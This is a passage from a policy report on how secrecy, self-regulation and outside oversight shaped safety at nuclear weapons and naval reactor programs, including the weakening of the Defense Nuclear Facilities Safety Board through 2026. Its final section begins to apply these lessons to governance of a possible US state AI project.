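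The audit covered laboratories and training reactors on land, so its findings don't extend to ships at sea. It also relied on the program's own badges and tests for workers' doses. Most of what outsiders know about the fleet comes from the program. NASA (2003) reported more than 5,400 years of combined reactor operation without a reactor accident, but a Naval Reactors official helped write and verify that section of its study. In its 2017 safety summary, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program told the NRC that all its workers had received less than 40 percent of the federal radiation limits. It was still publishing its own figures in the Department of Energy's *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026). The claim about accidents is easier to believe than the claims about routine exposure, because American nuclear ships visit foreign ports, where a large release would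 be hard to hide from local scientists, while outsiders couldn't easily detect a badge reading that was a little too low.

The program differs from Rocky Flats in ways that probably matter. NASA found that the program's main contractors, unlike Rockwell, earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gained nothing by finishing early. Headquarters also had far more people who could check a contractor's work. NASA put the number at about 300 engineers, while the program's deputy director, Thomas Beckett, put it at roughly half of 380 staff. Many people reported directly to the admiral in charge, including the heads of the field offices and contractors, who spoke to him privately at least every two weeks. The admiral serves for eight years, long enough to face the consequences of a shortcut.

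The program's customers also have unusually strong reasons to want safety. Crews sleep near the reactor. The ships need permission to enter the waters and ports of more than 50 countries and US dependencies, and one bad accident could end that access. Hanford's iodine, by contrast, fell on families who had no say in how much plutonium the AEC ordered. In the Navy, pressure to deliver a working reactor mostly reinforces the pressure to make it safe.

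Military reactor programs don't all turn out this way. The Soviet navy's program was also secret and self-regulated, but it had several fatal accidents, including a coolant failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and a refueling explosion near Vladivostok in 1985 that killed ten men. In January 1961, SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho owned by the AEC, exploded and killed its three operators. Naval Reactors now uses that accident in its training. Beckett warned the Safety Board that his program's lessons might not transfer, because other organizations have different missions, cultures and leaders.

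### Mayak

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the Soviet Union's first plutonium plant. It operated under even tighter secrecy than Hanford and an urgent order to match the American bomb. Between 1949 and 1956, the plant released about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste, mostly in 1950 and 1951, into the Techa, a small river where villagers drank, fished and watered their animals. The authorities later moved about 7,500 people away, many of them years after the worst exposure, and did not tell them the real reason. In a long-running study of about 30,000 people from villages along the river, deaths from leukemia and other cancers rose with dose, a much clearer result than anyone has obtained around Hanford.

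On September 29, 1957, one of Mayak's waste tanks exploded after its cooling failed and the waste dried out. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of this fell close by, but around a tenth drifted across the countryside, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people over the next two years. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

An exiled Soviet biologist, Zhores Medvedev, mentioned the explosion in a magazine article in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then found Soviet papers on fish and plants in radioactive lakes, published in ordinary scientific journals, and worked out from them roughly where and when the accident must have happened. The CIA had its own reports but released them only in 1977, after a Freedom of Information Act request. Until then, secrecy on both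 sides kept Hanford's neighbors from learning that a tank of such waste could explode.

Mayak combined extreme secrecy, self-regulation and haste, so it can't show which did the most harm. The standards of the 1950s cannot explain why it dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, because Hanford, using similar chemistry in the same years, was putting its most radioactive liquid into steel tanks. The tanks later leaked, but they kept most of that waste out of drinking water. Mayak's managers also had no Congress, courts or free press to worry about. Those institutions knew little about Hanford, but the possibility of embarrassment may still have restrained its managers.

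### Windscale

On October 10, 1957, operators at Windscale, a plutonium plant on the northwest coast of England, found that uranium fuel in one of its two reactors was burning. They put the fire out the next day by flooding the reactor with water, which could have caused an explosion. The fire probably released between 20,000 and 50,000 curies of iodine-131, several times as much as the Green Run.

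Pressure to produce bomb materials had contributed to the fire. Britain wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop it, and the plant had altered its fuel to increase output. It had also lengthened the intervals between the heat treatments that removed stored energy from the graphite. The fire started during one of those treatments.

Britain's nuclear program was secretive and self-regulating, yet it banned local milk within a few days of the 1957 Windscale fire and eventually extended the ban to about 200 square miles. Hanford gave its neighbors no warning when it released radioactive iodine in 1949. By 1957 scientists understood how iodine reached children through milk, so better knowledge explains part of the difference. But the British case also shows that officials who run a secret plant can warn people promptly if they choose to.

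Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, also directed the laboratory that designed Britain's bombs and needed Windscale's plutonium. His committee still finished a blunt report in about two weeks, and it criticized the instruments and the plant's organization as well as the operators' judgment. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the report because he feared it would discourage Congress from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain again. The government published a shorter account, which left many of the plant's staff feeling unfairly blamed, and kept the full report closed until 1988.

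Windscale therefore separates self-regulation from secrecy better than any other case here. The program criticized itself frankly and quickly. The government then kept the criticism secret, more for diplomatic reasons than to protect a weapon design, so the public could not use it. In 1959 Britain set up an outside inspectorate to license commercial reactors but exempted the authority that ran Windscale, much as the United States had exempted the AEC's own plants.

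### Chemical plants without state secrets

General Electric ran Hanford for most of the site's first two decades. From about 1947 to 1977, two of the company's factories in upstate New York also released up to 1.3 million pounds of PCBs, a group of toxic oils, into the Hudson River. These factories made electrical parts for ordinary customers. They had no classified mission and were not exempt from the law, though for most of those years the law required very little of them.

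Commercial factories could keep damaging secrets too. At Minamata, in Japan, the Chisso company discharged mercury into a bay where people fished. In 1959 a company doctor fed the factory's wastewater to a cat, which developed the nerve disease that was killing local people. Managers stopped the doctor from making the result public, and the factory kept discharging mercury until 1968.

Such cases show that heavy contamination can happen without classification. Low standards would explain them well, and self-regulation would explain them about as well, since these companies mostly decided for themselves what was safe to dump. Nobody can separate the two explanations for the period before the pollution laws of the 1970s, because weak standards and weak outside enforcement were largely the same thing until then.

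### Do regulators go easier on public plants?

Most of these cases compare outside regulation with none. An outside regulator may also work less well when the plant belongs to the government. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) offers an explanation. A public manager has to ask politicians for the money to comply, while a company can often pass the cost on to its customers. A fine on a public agency only takes money from taxpayers, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close an agency that provides an essential service. Public agencies also have political allies who can help them appeal.

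To test this, the two political scientists compared public and private facilities that do the same job. They used EPA records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. Their statistical models controlled for factors such as facility size, earlier violations, local poverty, state and year.

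| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air violation during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violation during the year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations, water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment, air violators | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine, air violators | 20% less likely | Yes |
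| Formal enforcement, water violators | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break these rules more often is fairly strong, though the gaps are modest. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference in air violations was no longer statistically significant. The evidence of leniency is weaker, since only the result for fines is clear. The sample also included few federally owned facilities (15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 utilities), and unlike Hanford, none of them made plutonium.

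Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious violation of the Clean Water Act. Most large sewage plants are public, and governments owned 71 percent of the major facilities in a later six-state sample, so public bodies would have made up about two-thirds of the violators even if they behaved no worse than companies. Violation rates are a better comparison. Davies and Probst found that public entities were more likely than private ones to be in violation, but warned that the data for comparing the sectors are poor.

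The six-state sample comes from a study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, and its results are more encouraging for outside regulation. They followed 728 private and 1,787 public facilities under the Clean Water Act from 1997 to 2016, according to the KU Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. Violations at public facilities fell after regulators took action against them, but the economists found no significant effect at private ones. Regulators also acted against city sewage plants more often than against companies, though they gave less attention to other public facilities.

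The studies suggest that outside enforcement can change how a public plant behaves, but that regulators may hesitate to use their strongest penalties. This fits Rocky Flats, where EPA's supervisor admitted going easier on DOE than he would have on a private company. But a sewage plant doesn't operate in secret or under presidential pressure to produce, so a weapons plant is probably harder to regulate than anything in these samples.

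### Why several reviewers can miss the same hazard

The weapons complex had plenty of reviewers, but they offered less assurance than their number suggested because so many of them relied on the operator's figures.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose three reviewers each catch a given hazard half the time. If they work independently, all three miss it one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Now suppose all three rely on the same report from the operator, which leaves the hazard out half the time, and they catch the hazard whenever the report includes it. Each reviewer still catches it half the time, but all three now miss it one time in two. With ten reviewers sharing the report, the chance that all of them miss it would still be one in two, whereas it would be below one in a thousand if they worked independently.

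Most real reviews fall somewhere in between. If the reviewers share the faulty source for a fraction *s* of hazards and work independently on the rest, all three miss a hazard with probability *s* × ½ + (1 − *s*) × ⅛, which is about 31 percent when *s* is one half.

The same arithmetic affects how much a clean result should reassure people. Someone who initially thinks a hazard is as likely as not should lower the chance to one in nine after three independent reviewers find nothing. If the reviewers shared a report, the chance falls only to one in three, the same as after a single review.

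Secrecy increases *s* in several ways. Few people have clearances, and many of them have worked for the program. Under need-to-know rules, the operator selects what each reviewer sees. Outsiders can't enter the site to take samples, and if the figures are classified, they can't notice that the figures are inconsistent. An open plant with a single source of data would have the same problem, but a university or a suspicious neighbor can sometimes create a second source there, as Martell and Poet did outside Rocky Flats.

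GAO's 1991 audit of Naval Reactors is better evidence than its secret 1968 audit of Hanford's tanks, partly because the auditors had measurements of their own in 1991 but not in 1968.

Naval Reactors tries to reduce *s* from the inside. NASA found that the program requires several safety analyses by different groups, and that managers have to seek out an opposing view if nobody offers one. Storm Kauffman, the program's director of reactor safety, told the Safety Board that employees race to be first to report a problem, so that the admiral hears about it through more than one channel. But the program also tends to recruit its engineers straight from college and trains them at the same school. People with the same training can share a blind spot that internal reviewers may not notice, however freely they argue.

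### The case for letting the operator judge

There is a serious case for self-regulation, and most of the evidence for it comes from Naval Reactors. The people who run a dangerous plant usually understand it best. When GAO compared the rules in 1991, the program required a shift supervisor at one of its training reactors to have a technical degree and at least five years of training. The NRC required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training at a nuclear plant. The NRC's own radiation specialists told GAO that the program tested its workers for internal contamination more thoroughly than most commercial plants did. A new outside agency would have to hire its experts from the program it regulated or hire people who knew less. Even the Safety Board has had former Naval Reactors staff as members.

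People may also be franker with colleagues than with someone who can fine them. In one month of 1989, inspectors at the program's Idaho site recorded 199 radiation safety deficiencies, nearly all of them minor. Contractor officials told GAO that they pursued small mistakes to avoid large ones. A plant that expected a penalty for each deficiency might well record fewer. When prosecutors investigated Rocky Flats, few of its employees cooperated.

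An operator can also act without waiting for a hearing. In 1971 Naval Reactors began adopting the Navy's new asbestos rules within a month, although it was exempt from the federal standards behind them. Hanford likewise cut its iodine releases in the late 1940s. When one organization is responsible for everything, its managers can't excuse an accident by saying that a regulator approved the design. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran Naval Reactors for 34 years, insisted that someone always be personally responsible.

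This is a good argument for having a highly skilled operator with its own inspectors, but a much less convincing one against also having an outside regulator. Naval Reactors often asked the NRC to review its designs, and New York State inspected its two sites there 24 times from January 1988 to June 1990, including surprise visits, without reporting any loss of candor or speed. Hanford had expertise too. Herbert Parker and his staff understood radiation as well as almost anyone, but they still decided not to tell the public about the ruthenium particles. The benefits of self-regulation depend on managers who want to find bad news and are able to act on it. Congress can't easily tell from outside whether a secret program has such managers, and it has no quick way to replace them once they leave.

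### How little the cases can settle

Six kinds of program are too few to separate four causes, especially when the causes tend to occur together. Governments usually classify work they consider urgent, and they are reluctant to let outsiders stop it. None of the cases is a secret plant that made plutonium under a strong outside regulator from the beginning, which would be the most direct test of self-regulation.

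The programs also differed in ways unrelated to the four explanations. Separating plutonium creates far more liquid waste than running a submarine. Hanford had dry soil to absorb its waste, while Mayak had a small river close by. People also tend to cite Naval Reactors because it succeeded, which makes careful self-regulation seem more common than it may be.

Changes within a single program are sometimes more informative, because the site and the technology stay the same. Hanford's iodine releases fell after 1947 while secrecy and self-regulation continued, which suggests that wartime urgency had caused much of the earlier harm. Its tanks kept leaking for decades after that urgency had passed, which self-regulation explains better. Outside checks introduced in the late 1980s might have been a cleaner test if the Cold War had not been ending and the plants shutting down at the same time. Matthews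 told the Safety Board's hearing that risks fell in those years mainly because hardly anyone was doing much work.

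## What happened when outside checks were added and weakened, 1988 to 2026

Congress began adding outside checks to the weapons complex in 1988, just as production was stopping. Hanford's last plutonium reactor had shut down in January 1987, the Savannah River reactors stopped in 1988, and Rocky Flats stopped making bomb cores in late 1989. Under the new checks, some outsiders could only advise DOE, while others could fine it.

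### How the Safety Board works

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, and it began work in October 1989. The Board has seats for five nuclear safety experts, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. According to GAO (2025), it is the only federal agency that independently oversees public health and safety at DOE's roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities. The law excludes Naval Reactors and the transport of nuclear explosives from the Board's oversight.

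The Board's engineers work at the largest sites and write regular reports on what they see. DOE must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The Secretary of Energy can deny someone access only if they lack a security clearance or don't need the access for their job. The Board can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses.

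The Board's most powerful tool is a formal recommendation to the Secretary, who must accept or reject it in writing, normally within 45 days. If the Secretary accepts, DOE has to produce a plan and carry it out within a year, or explain the delay to Congress. The Board cannot fine anyone, withhold a permit or stop work, so in this report's terms it provides external advice.

When production stopped, workers had left plutonium in pipes, tanks and cans that were never meant to store it for years. In 1994 the Board urged DOE to put the most dangerous material into a stable form within two to three years. DOE accepted the recommendation and set 2002 as its target for finishing the whole job, but it missed that date at several sites. Hanford finished in 2004. The Board kept DOE working on a real hazard for a decade but couldn't make DOE meet the schedule.

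Later recommendations had less effect. In 2019 the Board called for better protection of workers at Savannah River's tritium plants, where a severe fire could expose people in nearby buildings. DOE rejected the recommendation. It accepted a 2020 recommendation to strengthen its nuclear safety rules. The most important step was a new safety order, due in December 2024, but in May 2025 DOE wrote that it could not estimate when it would finish the order, according to the Board's January report to Congress (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

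### Fines for contractors and for DOE

In August 1988 Congress also let DOE fine its contractors up to $100,000 a day for each violation of its nuclear safety rules. The same law renewed the government's promise to cover the contractors' losses from a nuclear accident, so the fines partly substituted for the financial risk that ordinary companies face.

DOE could fine contractors only for violating formal regulations, which took it years to write, and it issued no penalties until 1996. Congress had also exempted several contractors by name, including the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Congress ended the exemption for new contracts in 2005. The fines made self-regulation stricter but did not replace it, because DOE was still fining companies for mistakes in work that it had ordered and supervised.

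The states wanted to fine DOE itself. Ohio had sued over hazardous waste at Fernald, a plant near Cincinnati that made uranium metal for the reactors at Hanford and Savannah River. In April 1992, less than a month after Rockwell pleaded guilty in Colorado, the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* that a court could fine a federal agency for disobeying a court order, but a state could not fine one for past violations. The government is immune from such penalties unless Congress clearly waives that immunity, and the majority found that neither RCRA nor the Clean Water Act did so. Three justices disagreed in part.

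Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992, which let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous waste law and let EPA issue orders against them. DOE had no lawful way to treat much of its mixed waste, so Congress gave it three years before it could face fines for storing that waste. In the meantime, DOE had to list its mixed waste and submit a treatment plan for each site to the state or EPA for approval.

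The 1992 Act created external regulation of mixed waste, with real penalties. It did not change the ruling on water pollution or give states authority over purely radioactive material. DOE now needs a state's permission for some of its most important work. For example, Washington State authorized it to start feeding radioactive waste into a new treatment plant at Hanford in 2025 (Department of Energy, 2026).

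### The openness initiative

In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed that the United States had secretly conducted 204 nuclear tests. She also released figures on the country's plutonium and promised to open the records on radiation experiments, which led President Clinton to appoint ACHRE the next month. DOE later declassified many documents.

The initiative reduced secrecy but did not change who enforced the safety rules. In 1994 O'Leary ordered a review of how DOE sites stored about 26 metric tons of plutonium, and DOE published the resulting list of 299 safety problems. Outsiders could then check DOE's progress against its own findings. But like the Tiger Teams, the review depended on a secretary who wanted it. In 1998, after reviewers found that DOE had accidentally released some weapons information, Congress ordered a much slower page-by-page check of records. The reversal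 was partly reasonable because the files did contain details about weapons, but historians lost access to many records that had nothing to do with weapons design.

### Why DOE kept its role as regulator

O'Leary also appointed an advisory committee to consider whether DOE should keep regulating its own nuclear safety. In December 1995 the committee concluded that outside bodies should enforce nearly all safety rules at DOE's nuclear sites. OSHA would protect workers from ordinary industrial hazards, and EPA would keep its environmental role. For nuclear safety, the members could not agree whether to use the NRC or turn the Safety Board into a true regulator. A year later O'Leary chose the NRC and said DOE would ask Congress to phase in the transfer over about ten years.

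Her successor, Federico Peña, agreed with the NRC to test the idea first. In 1998 and 1999, NRC staff carried out mock regulation at three facilities that did not make weapons: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemistry center at Oak Ridge, and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. They found that most of what they examined could meet NRC standards with few changes and at modest cost.

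DOE drew the opposite conclusion from the same trials. It argued that the benefits would be small and the costs uncertain, and that nobody had settled questions such as whether DOE or the contractor should hold the license. In 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the plan. In 1998 the Safety Board had also advised Congress against licensing the weapons plants, citing cost and national security.

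The objections were stronger for old weapons plants than for laboratories. A plutonium building from the 1950s was not designed to meet modern licensing requirements, and upgrading one that was about to close could waste money. But DOE and the Board both had an interest in opposing a transfer to the NRC, which would have reduced DOE's authority and perhaps left the Board with no role. The trials also missed a chance to study outside regulation where its effect was most uncertain, because they did not include a weapons plant.

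### Two tests of the mixed system

By the early 2000s, DOE regulated its own nuclear safety with advice from the Safety Board, while the states and EPA regulated its hazardous waste. Two accidents at different sites show how well this arrangement worked.

On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a DOE disposal site in a salt bed half a mile under the New Mexico desert. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral absorbent. The mixture heated up until the drum failed. Twenty-two workers took in small amounts of radioactive material, and a little escaped through leaky dampers in the ventilation system. The site did not accept waste again for about three years.

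EPA and New Mexico regulated the site and the Safety Board reviewed it, but none of them prevented the accident. The mistake had happened at another site, in a packing procedure that DOE and its contractors were supposed to check. DOE's investigators concluded that the accident was preventable.

The response was very different from what happened at Rocky Flats in the 1960s. Within five days, a monitoring center run by New Mexico State University announced that it had found plutonium and americium on an air filter more than half a mile from the plant. DOE published its own detailed investigations. New Mexico proposed fines of $54 million, more than 500 times EPA's 1988 penalty at Rocky Flats after inflation, and eventually accepted about $74 million in road, water and other projects. Taxpayers paid for those projects, but DOE also cut the contractor's fee for running Los Alamos that year by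 about 90 percent. Outside checks made the accident hard to hide and expensive, though they did not prevent it.

The second case began at Los Alamos in August 2011, when technicians laid eight rods of plutonium side by side to photograph them. This risked a chain reaction, and a supervisor who noticed increased the risk by having people move the rods immediately. Many of the laboratory's specialists in preventing such accidents had already left or soon would. In June 2013, after criticism from the Safety Board and DOE, the laboratory's director halted most work in the plutonium building. Full operations did not resume for more than three years.

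A Cold War manager probably would not have stopped plutonium work for that long, so the pause is some evidence that standards had changed. The Board's published reports also let outsiders follow the problem. But the country needed almost no new bomb cores in 2013, so the pause disrupted weapons production much less than it would have in 1963.

### What improved, and what deserves the credit

Whether the checks worked depends on the measure.

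| Measure | Change after 1988 | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| New waste from making plutonium | Almost ended | End of production |
| Unstable plutonium left in buildings | DOE stabilized most of it by the mid-2000s | Safety Board pressure and cleanup money |
| Illegal storage of mixed waste | DOE had to follow approved treatment plans | The 1992 Act |
| Public knowledge of accidents | Days instead of years or decades | Outside monitors, states and more openness |

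New contamination fell mostly because production ended. The reactors had stopped making new fuel to dissolve before the Board hired its first engineers or any state could fine DOE. A simple comparison of the 1960s with the 1990s would therefore make the new checks look much more effective than they were.

Ending production did not make the leftover material safe, however. Plutonium in corroding cans became more dangerous over time, and drums of mixed waste remained illegal until someone treated them. In these cases the outside checks better explain the improvement, although DOE could not have done the work without large cleanup budgets.

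Outside scrutiny of safety also helped to end production, and ending production did more than any other change to reduce pollution. DOE meant the shutdowns at Savannah River and Rocky Flats to be temporary. It spent years trying to convince reviewers that the plants could restart safely, but the Cold War ended before it succeeded. Nobody can say how long the plants would have stayed closed if the Soviet Union had survived.

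### The 2018 order and Congress's reply

In May 2018 DOE issued an order that let it decide what the Safety Board needed to see. The order also limited the Board mainly to the safety of people outside a site's boundary, though thousands of workers inside could be closer to an accident. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) describes a recommendation of the kind this limit could exclude. In 2012 the Board had recommended cleaning up a contaminated building at Savannah River because a fire there could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation far above annual limits.

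Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 2020. It narrowed the grounds on which the Secretary could refuse access and barred the Board from publishing confidential policy discussions that DOE shared with it. DOE replaced the order in June 2020. In 2022, at Congress's direction, DOE and the Board signed an agreement on how they would work together.

According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the same act also ended, in most cases, the practice of letting members stay after their terms expired until someone replaced them. The act better protected the Board from DOE, but this change left it more vulnerable to a President or Senate that did not fill its seats.

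### A board with one member

The vacancies began before the second Trump administration. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) notes that the Board had not had five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2025 its chair retired, leaving two members, one short of a quorum. The acting chairman's term ended that October, and Patricia Lee became the only member. By November 2025 the President had sent the Senate no nominations, and Lee was still the only member in the summer of 2026.

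GAO warned that the Board could not issue formal recommendations or hold hearings with only one member. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board would lose its power to issue recommendations in January 2026, after a full year without a quorum. Its staff could still inspect sites and write letters, and Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, notes that they were still reviewing the plutonium building at Los Alamos. But the Board could no longer issue formal recommendations, the only procedure that obliges the Secretary to accept or reject its advice in public.

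The Board's access then got worse. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that DOE had denied it nothing in the previous six months. In January 2026 it again reported no formal denials, but it described five months of failed attempts to discuss fire safety at an underground laboratory in Nevada. Meanwhile, leaders of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, conditionally exempted the laboratory from some fire safety requirements. NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justified, and the leaders made the decision before the Board could exercise its right to advise on it.

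On March 10, 2026, two senior DOE officials sent the field offices a memorandum on how to deal with the Board. They told staff who thought a request might exceed the Board's authority not to provide the information and to ask headquarters instead. One of the officials was James McConnell. In 2003, when he worked for the Board, he had said at its hearing that DOE's roles as owner, customer and enforcer sometimes conflict.

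In the memorandum, DOE defended tighter limits by arguing that the Board only advises, that DOE must protect confidential discussions within the executive branch, and that the law does not let the Board oversee the safety of nuclear weapons themselves. The first and last points are correct, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out in an April letter to the Secretary that DOE had left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its work. The Board also has the better argument about confidential discussions, because Congress would have had little reason to ban it from publishing such information if DOE were free to withhold it.

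By July 10 the list had grown to eight explicit denials. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". NNSA had stopped letting the Board's staff listen to a regular safety call with its sites, and had withheld the schedule of hazardous underground experiments in Nevada. It had also refused to share the expert reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, because the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes."

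Some requests received no final answer. Board staff had been reviewing the electrical testers that Pantex uses on weapons, because stray current near explosives could be very dangerous. NNSA met with the staff twice, then paused its cooperation in March while it considered whether the review was within the Board's authority, and the Board could not finish the review.

DOE's strongest evidence that it still cooperates with the Board is its own count, reported to Congress in May 2026, of more than 3,000 documents provided in response to 181 requests. That count covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The Board says the increase in requests left unanswered by NNSA's sites began in October 2025.

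The public also lost information when the Board stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported as late as November 23 that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

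### Safety orders rewritten out of public view

Much of DOE's safety system consists of internal orders, which it can change without asking for public comment. In January 2026, NPR revealed that DOE had rewritten more than a dozen of them without publishing the new versions (Brumfiel 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*). These orders govern experimental commercial reactors in a pilot program, not weapons plants. They are relevant because DOE was again both promoting and regulating a technology, under a presidential order to have three reactors running by July 4, 2026.

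DOE had cut more than 750 pages from its orders, about two-thirds of the original text. It replaced seven security directives totaling over 500 pages with one of 23 pages. The new orders no longer required operators to assign an engineer to each critical safety system, or to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even when it was already under the legal limit. Discharging radioactive material into public sewers had been "prohibited" and now "should be avoided". DOE had shared the orders with the companies it was regulating, but not with the people who would live near their facilities.

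In its defense, DOE said it was speeding up reviews while keeping safety and security standards. It described the copies it had shared as part of an "iterative effort", although the ones NPR saw were marked "Approved". DOE published the orders in February, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

Critics objected to both the changes and the way DOE made them. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, said that relaxing standards in secret would damage public trust. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought companies could now largely decide their own security. Some of the cuts had more support. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office under President Biden, agreed that the rule on low exposure was worth reconsidering because operators had often applied it too strictly. But she said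 that the changes loosened standards overall and that the public should have had a chance to discuss them.

The program met its deadline. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Unleashing Commercial Nuclear Power in the United States* lists a fourth reactor that achieved a chain reaction on July 4. That test ran at essentially zero power, so it provides little evidence of how safely the reactor would run at full power under the new orders.

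A separate DOE initiative, first called Project Velocity, did reach the weapons plants. DOE reviewed roughly 80 internal orders to speed up work across the weapons complex, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). In March the Board complained that it could not tell which safety standards were about to change. DOE announced the first results in August. Two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, counted 46 revised directives and four canceled ones in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Exchange Monitor put the total at about 58 in *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

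The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) argues that the changes remove duplicate requirements and answer more than 30 years of complaints about complexity from Congress, GAO and the National Academies. Longer rules do not always make sites safer, and Rocky Flats broke many rules that were clear. Kaptur and Murray worry that DOE has ended standardized reporting of accidents and injuries, and they asked its inspector general to examine how much contractors influenced the changes. Their concern about reporting is the more serious, because without it DOE would find it harder to notice harm from its other changes.

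DOE was also becoming less able to check its own sites. GAO found that staff cuts had reduced NNSA's oversight of nuclear material security (Newhouse, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, 2026). The states kept their power over hazardous waste, since only Congress can repeal it. But New Mexico's top environmental official warned that the administration might try to limit the state's oversight of Los Alamos (Raw Story, *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear watchdogs*, 2026).

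It is too early to know whether the weaker checks have made the plants more dangerous, and it may be hard to find out. DOE is also raising production of plutonium cores, so any increase in accidents could come from faster work, weaker oversight or both. A year without reported problems would not be very reassuring either, because the Board's staff can no longer see some of the records where they used to find problems.

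## What the record predicts for a state AI project

DOE also has a large AI program. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to start the Genesis Mission, which links the DOE laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use them to train AI models. His order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a DOE post that called AI "the next Manhattan Project". But Genesis is meant to speed up science, and DOE has not announced a plan to build the most capable general-purpose AI itself. As of early December 2026, private companies build the leading American models, and no American state AI project is publicly known. A secret one could exist, though its data centers and electricity use would be hard to hide.

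The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a task force, not a developer. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, and that it asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the task force plans a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, and that it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

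The task force is supposed to carry out an accord that Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed in September. The companies promised better security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, and Trump calls the accord "morally binding". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that the companies will set up a body to write their own safety standards, with voluntary guidance from the government. So in late 2026, AI companies largely regulate themselves, and the government has not taken over their work.

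In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all mental work. The government might not have to buy the AI companies to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the President compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the supply of materials. Read literally, the Act would also let him reserve the necessary computing power for one project, though it is disputed whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Private contractors would then do work that the government ordered, much as they do in the weapons complex.

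Existing law would do little to restrain such a project. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and its rules for general-purpose models apply to developers who put those models on the European market. In the United States, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a secret project might never release anything. Each would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the same President as the project would. Courts are also unlikely to impose a law's penalties on federal agencies unless Congress clearly says that they apply, as the states found when they tried to fine DOE.

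### The arguments over a secret project

The main argument for a state project is that companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies. A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that only the government could protect the weights from China. He also thought that a secure lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe before using them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, found that American AI facilities were badly exposed to espionage and sabotage, and argued that a national project would need strong security from the start.

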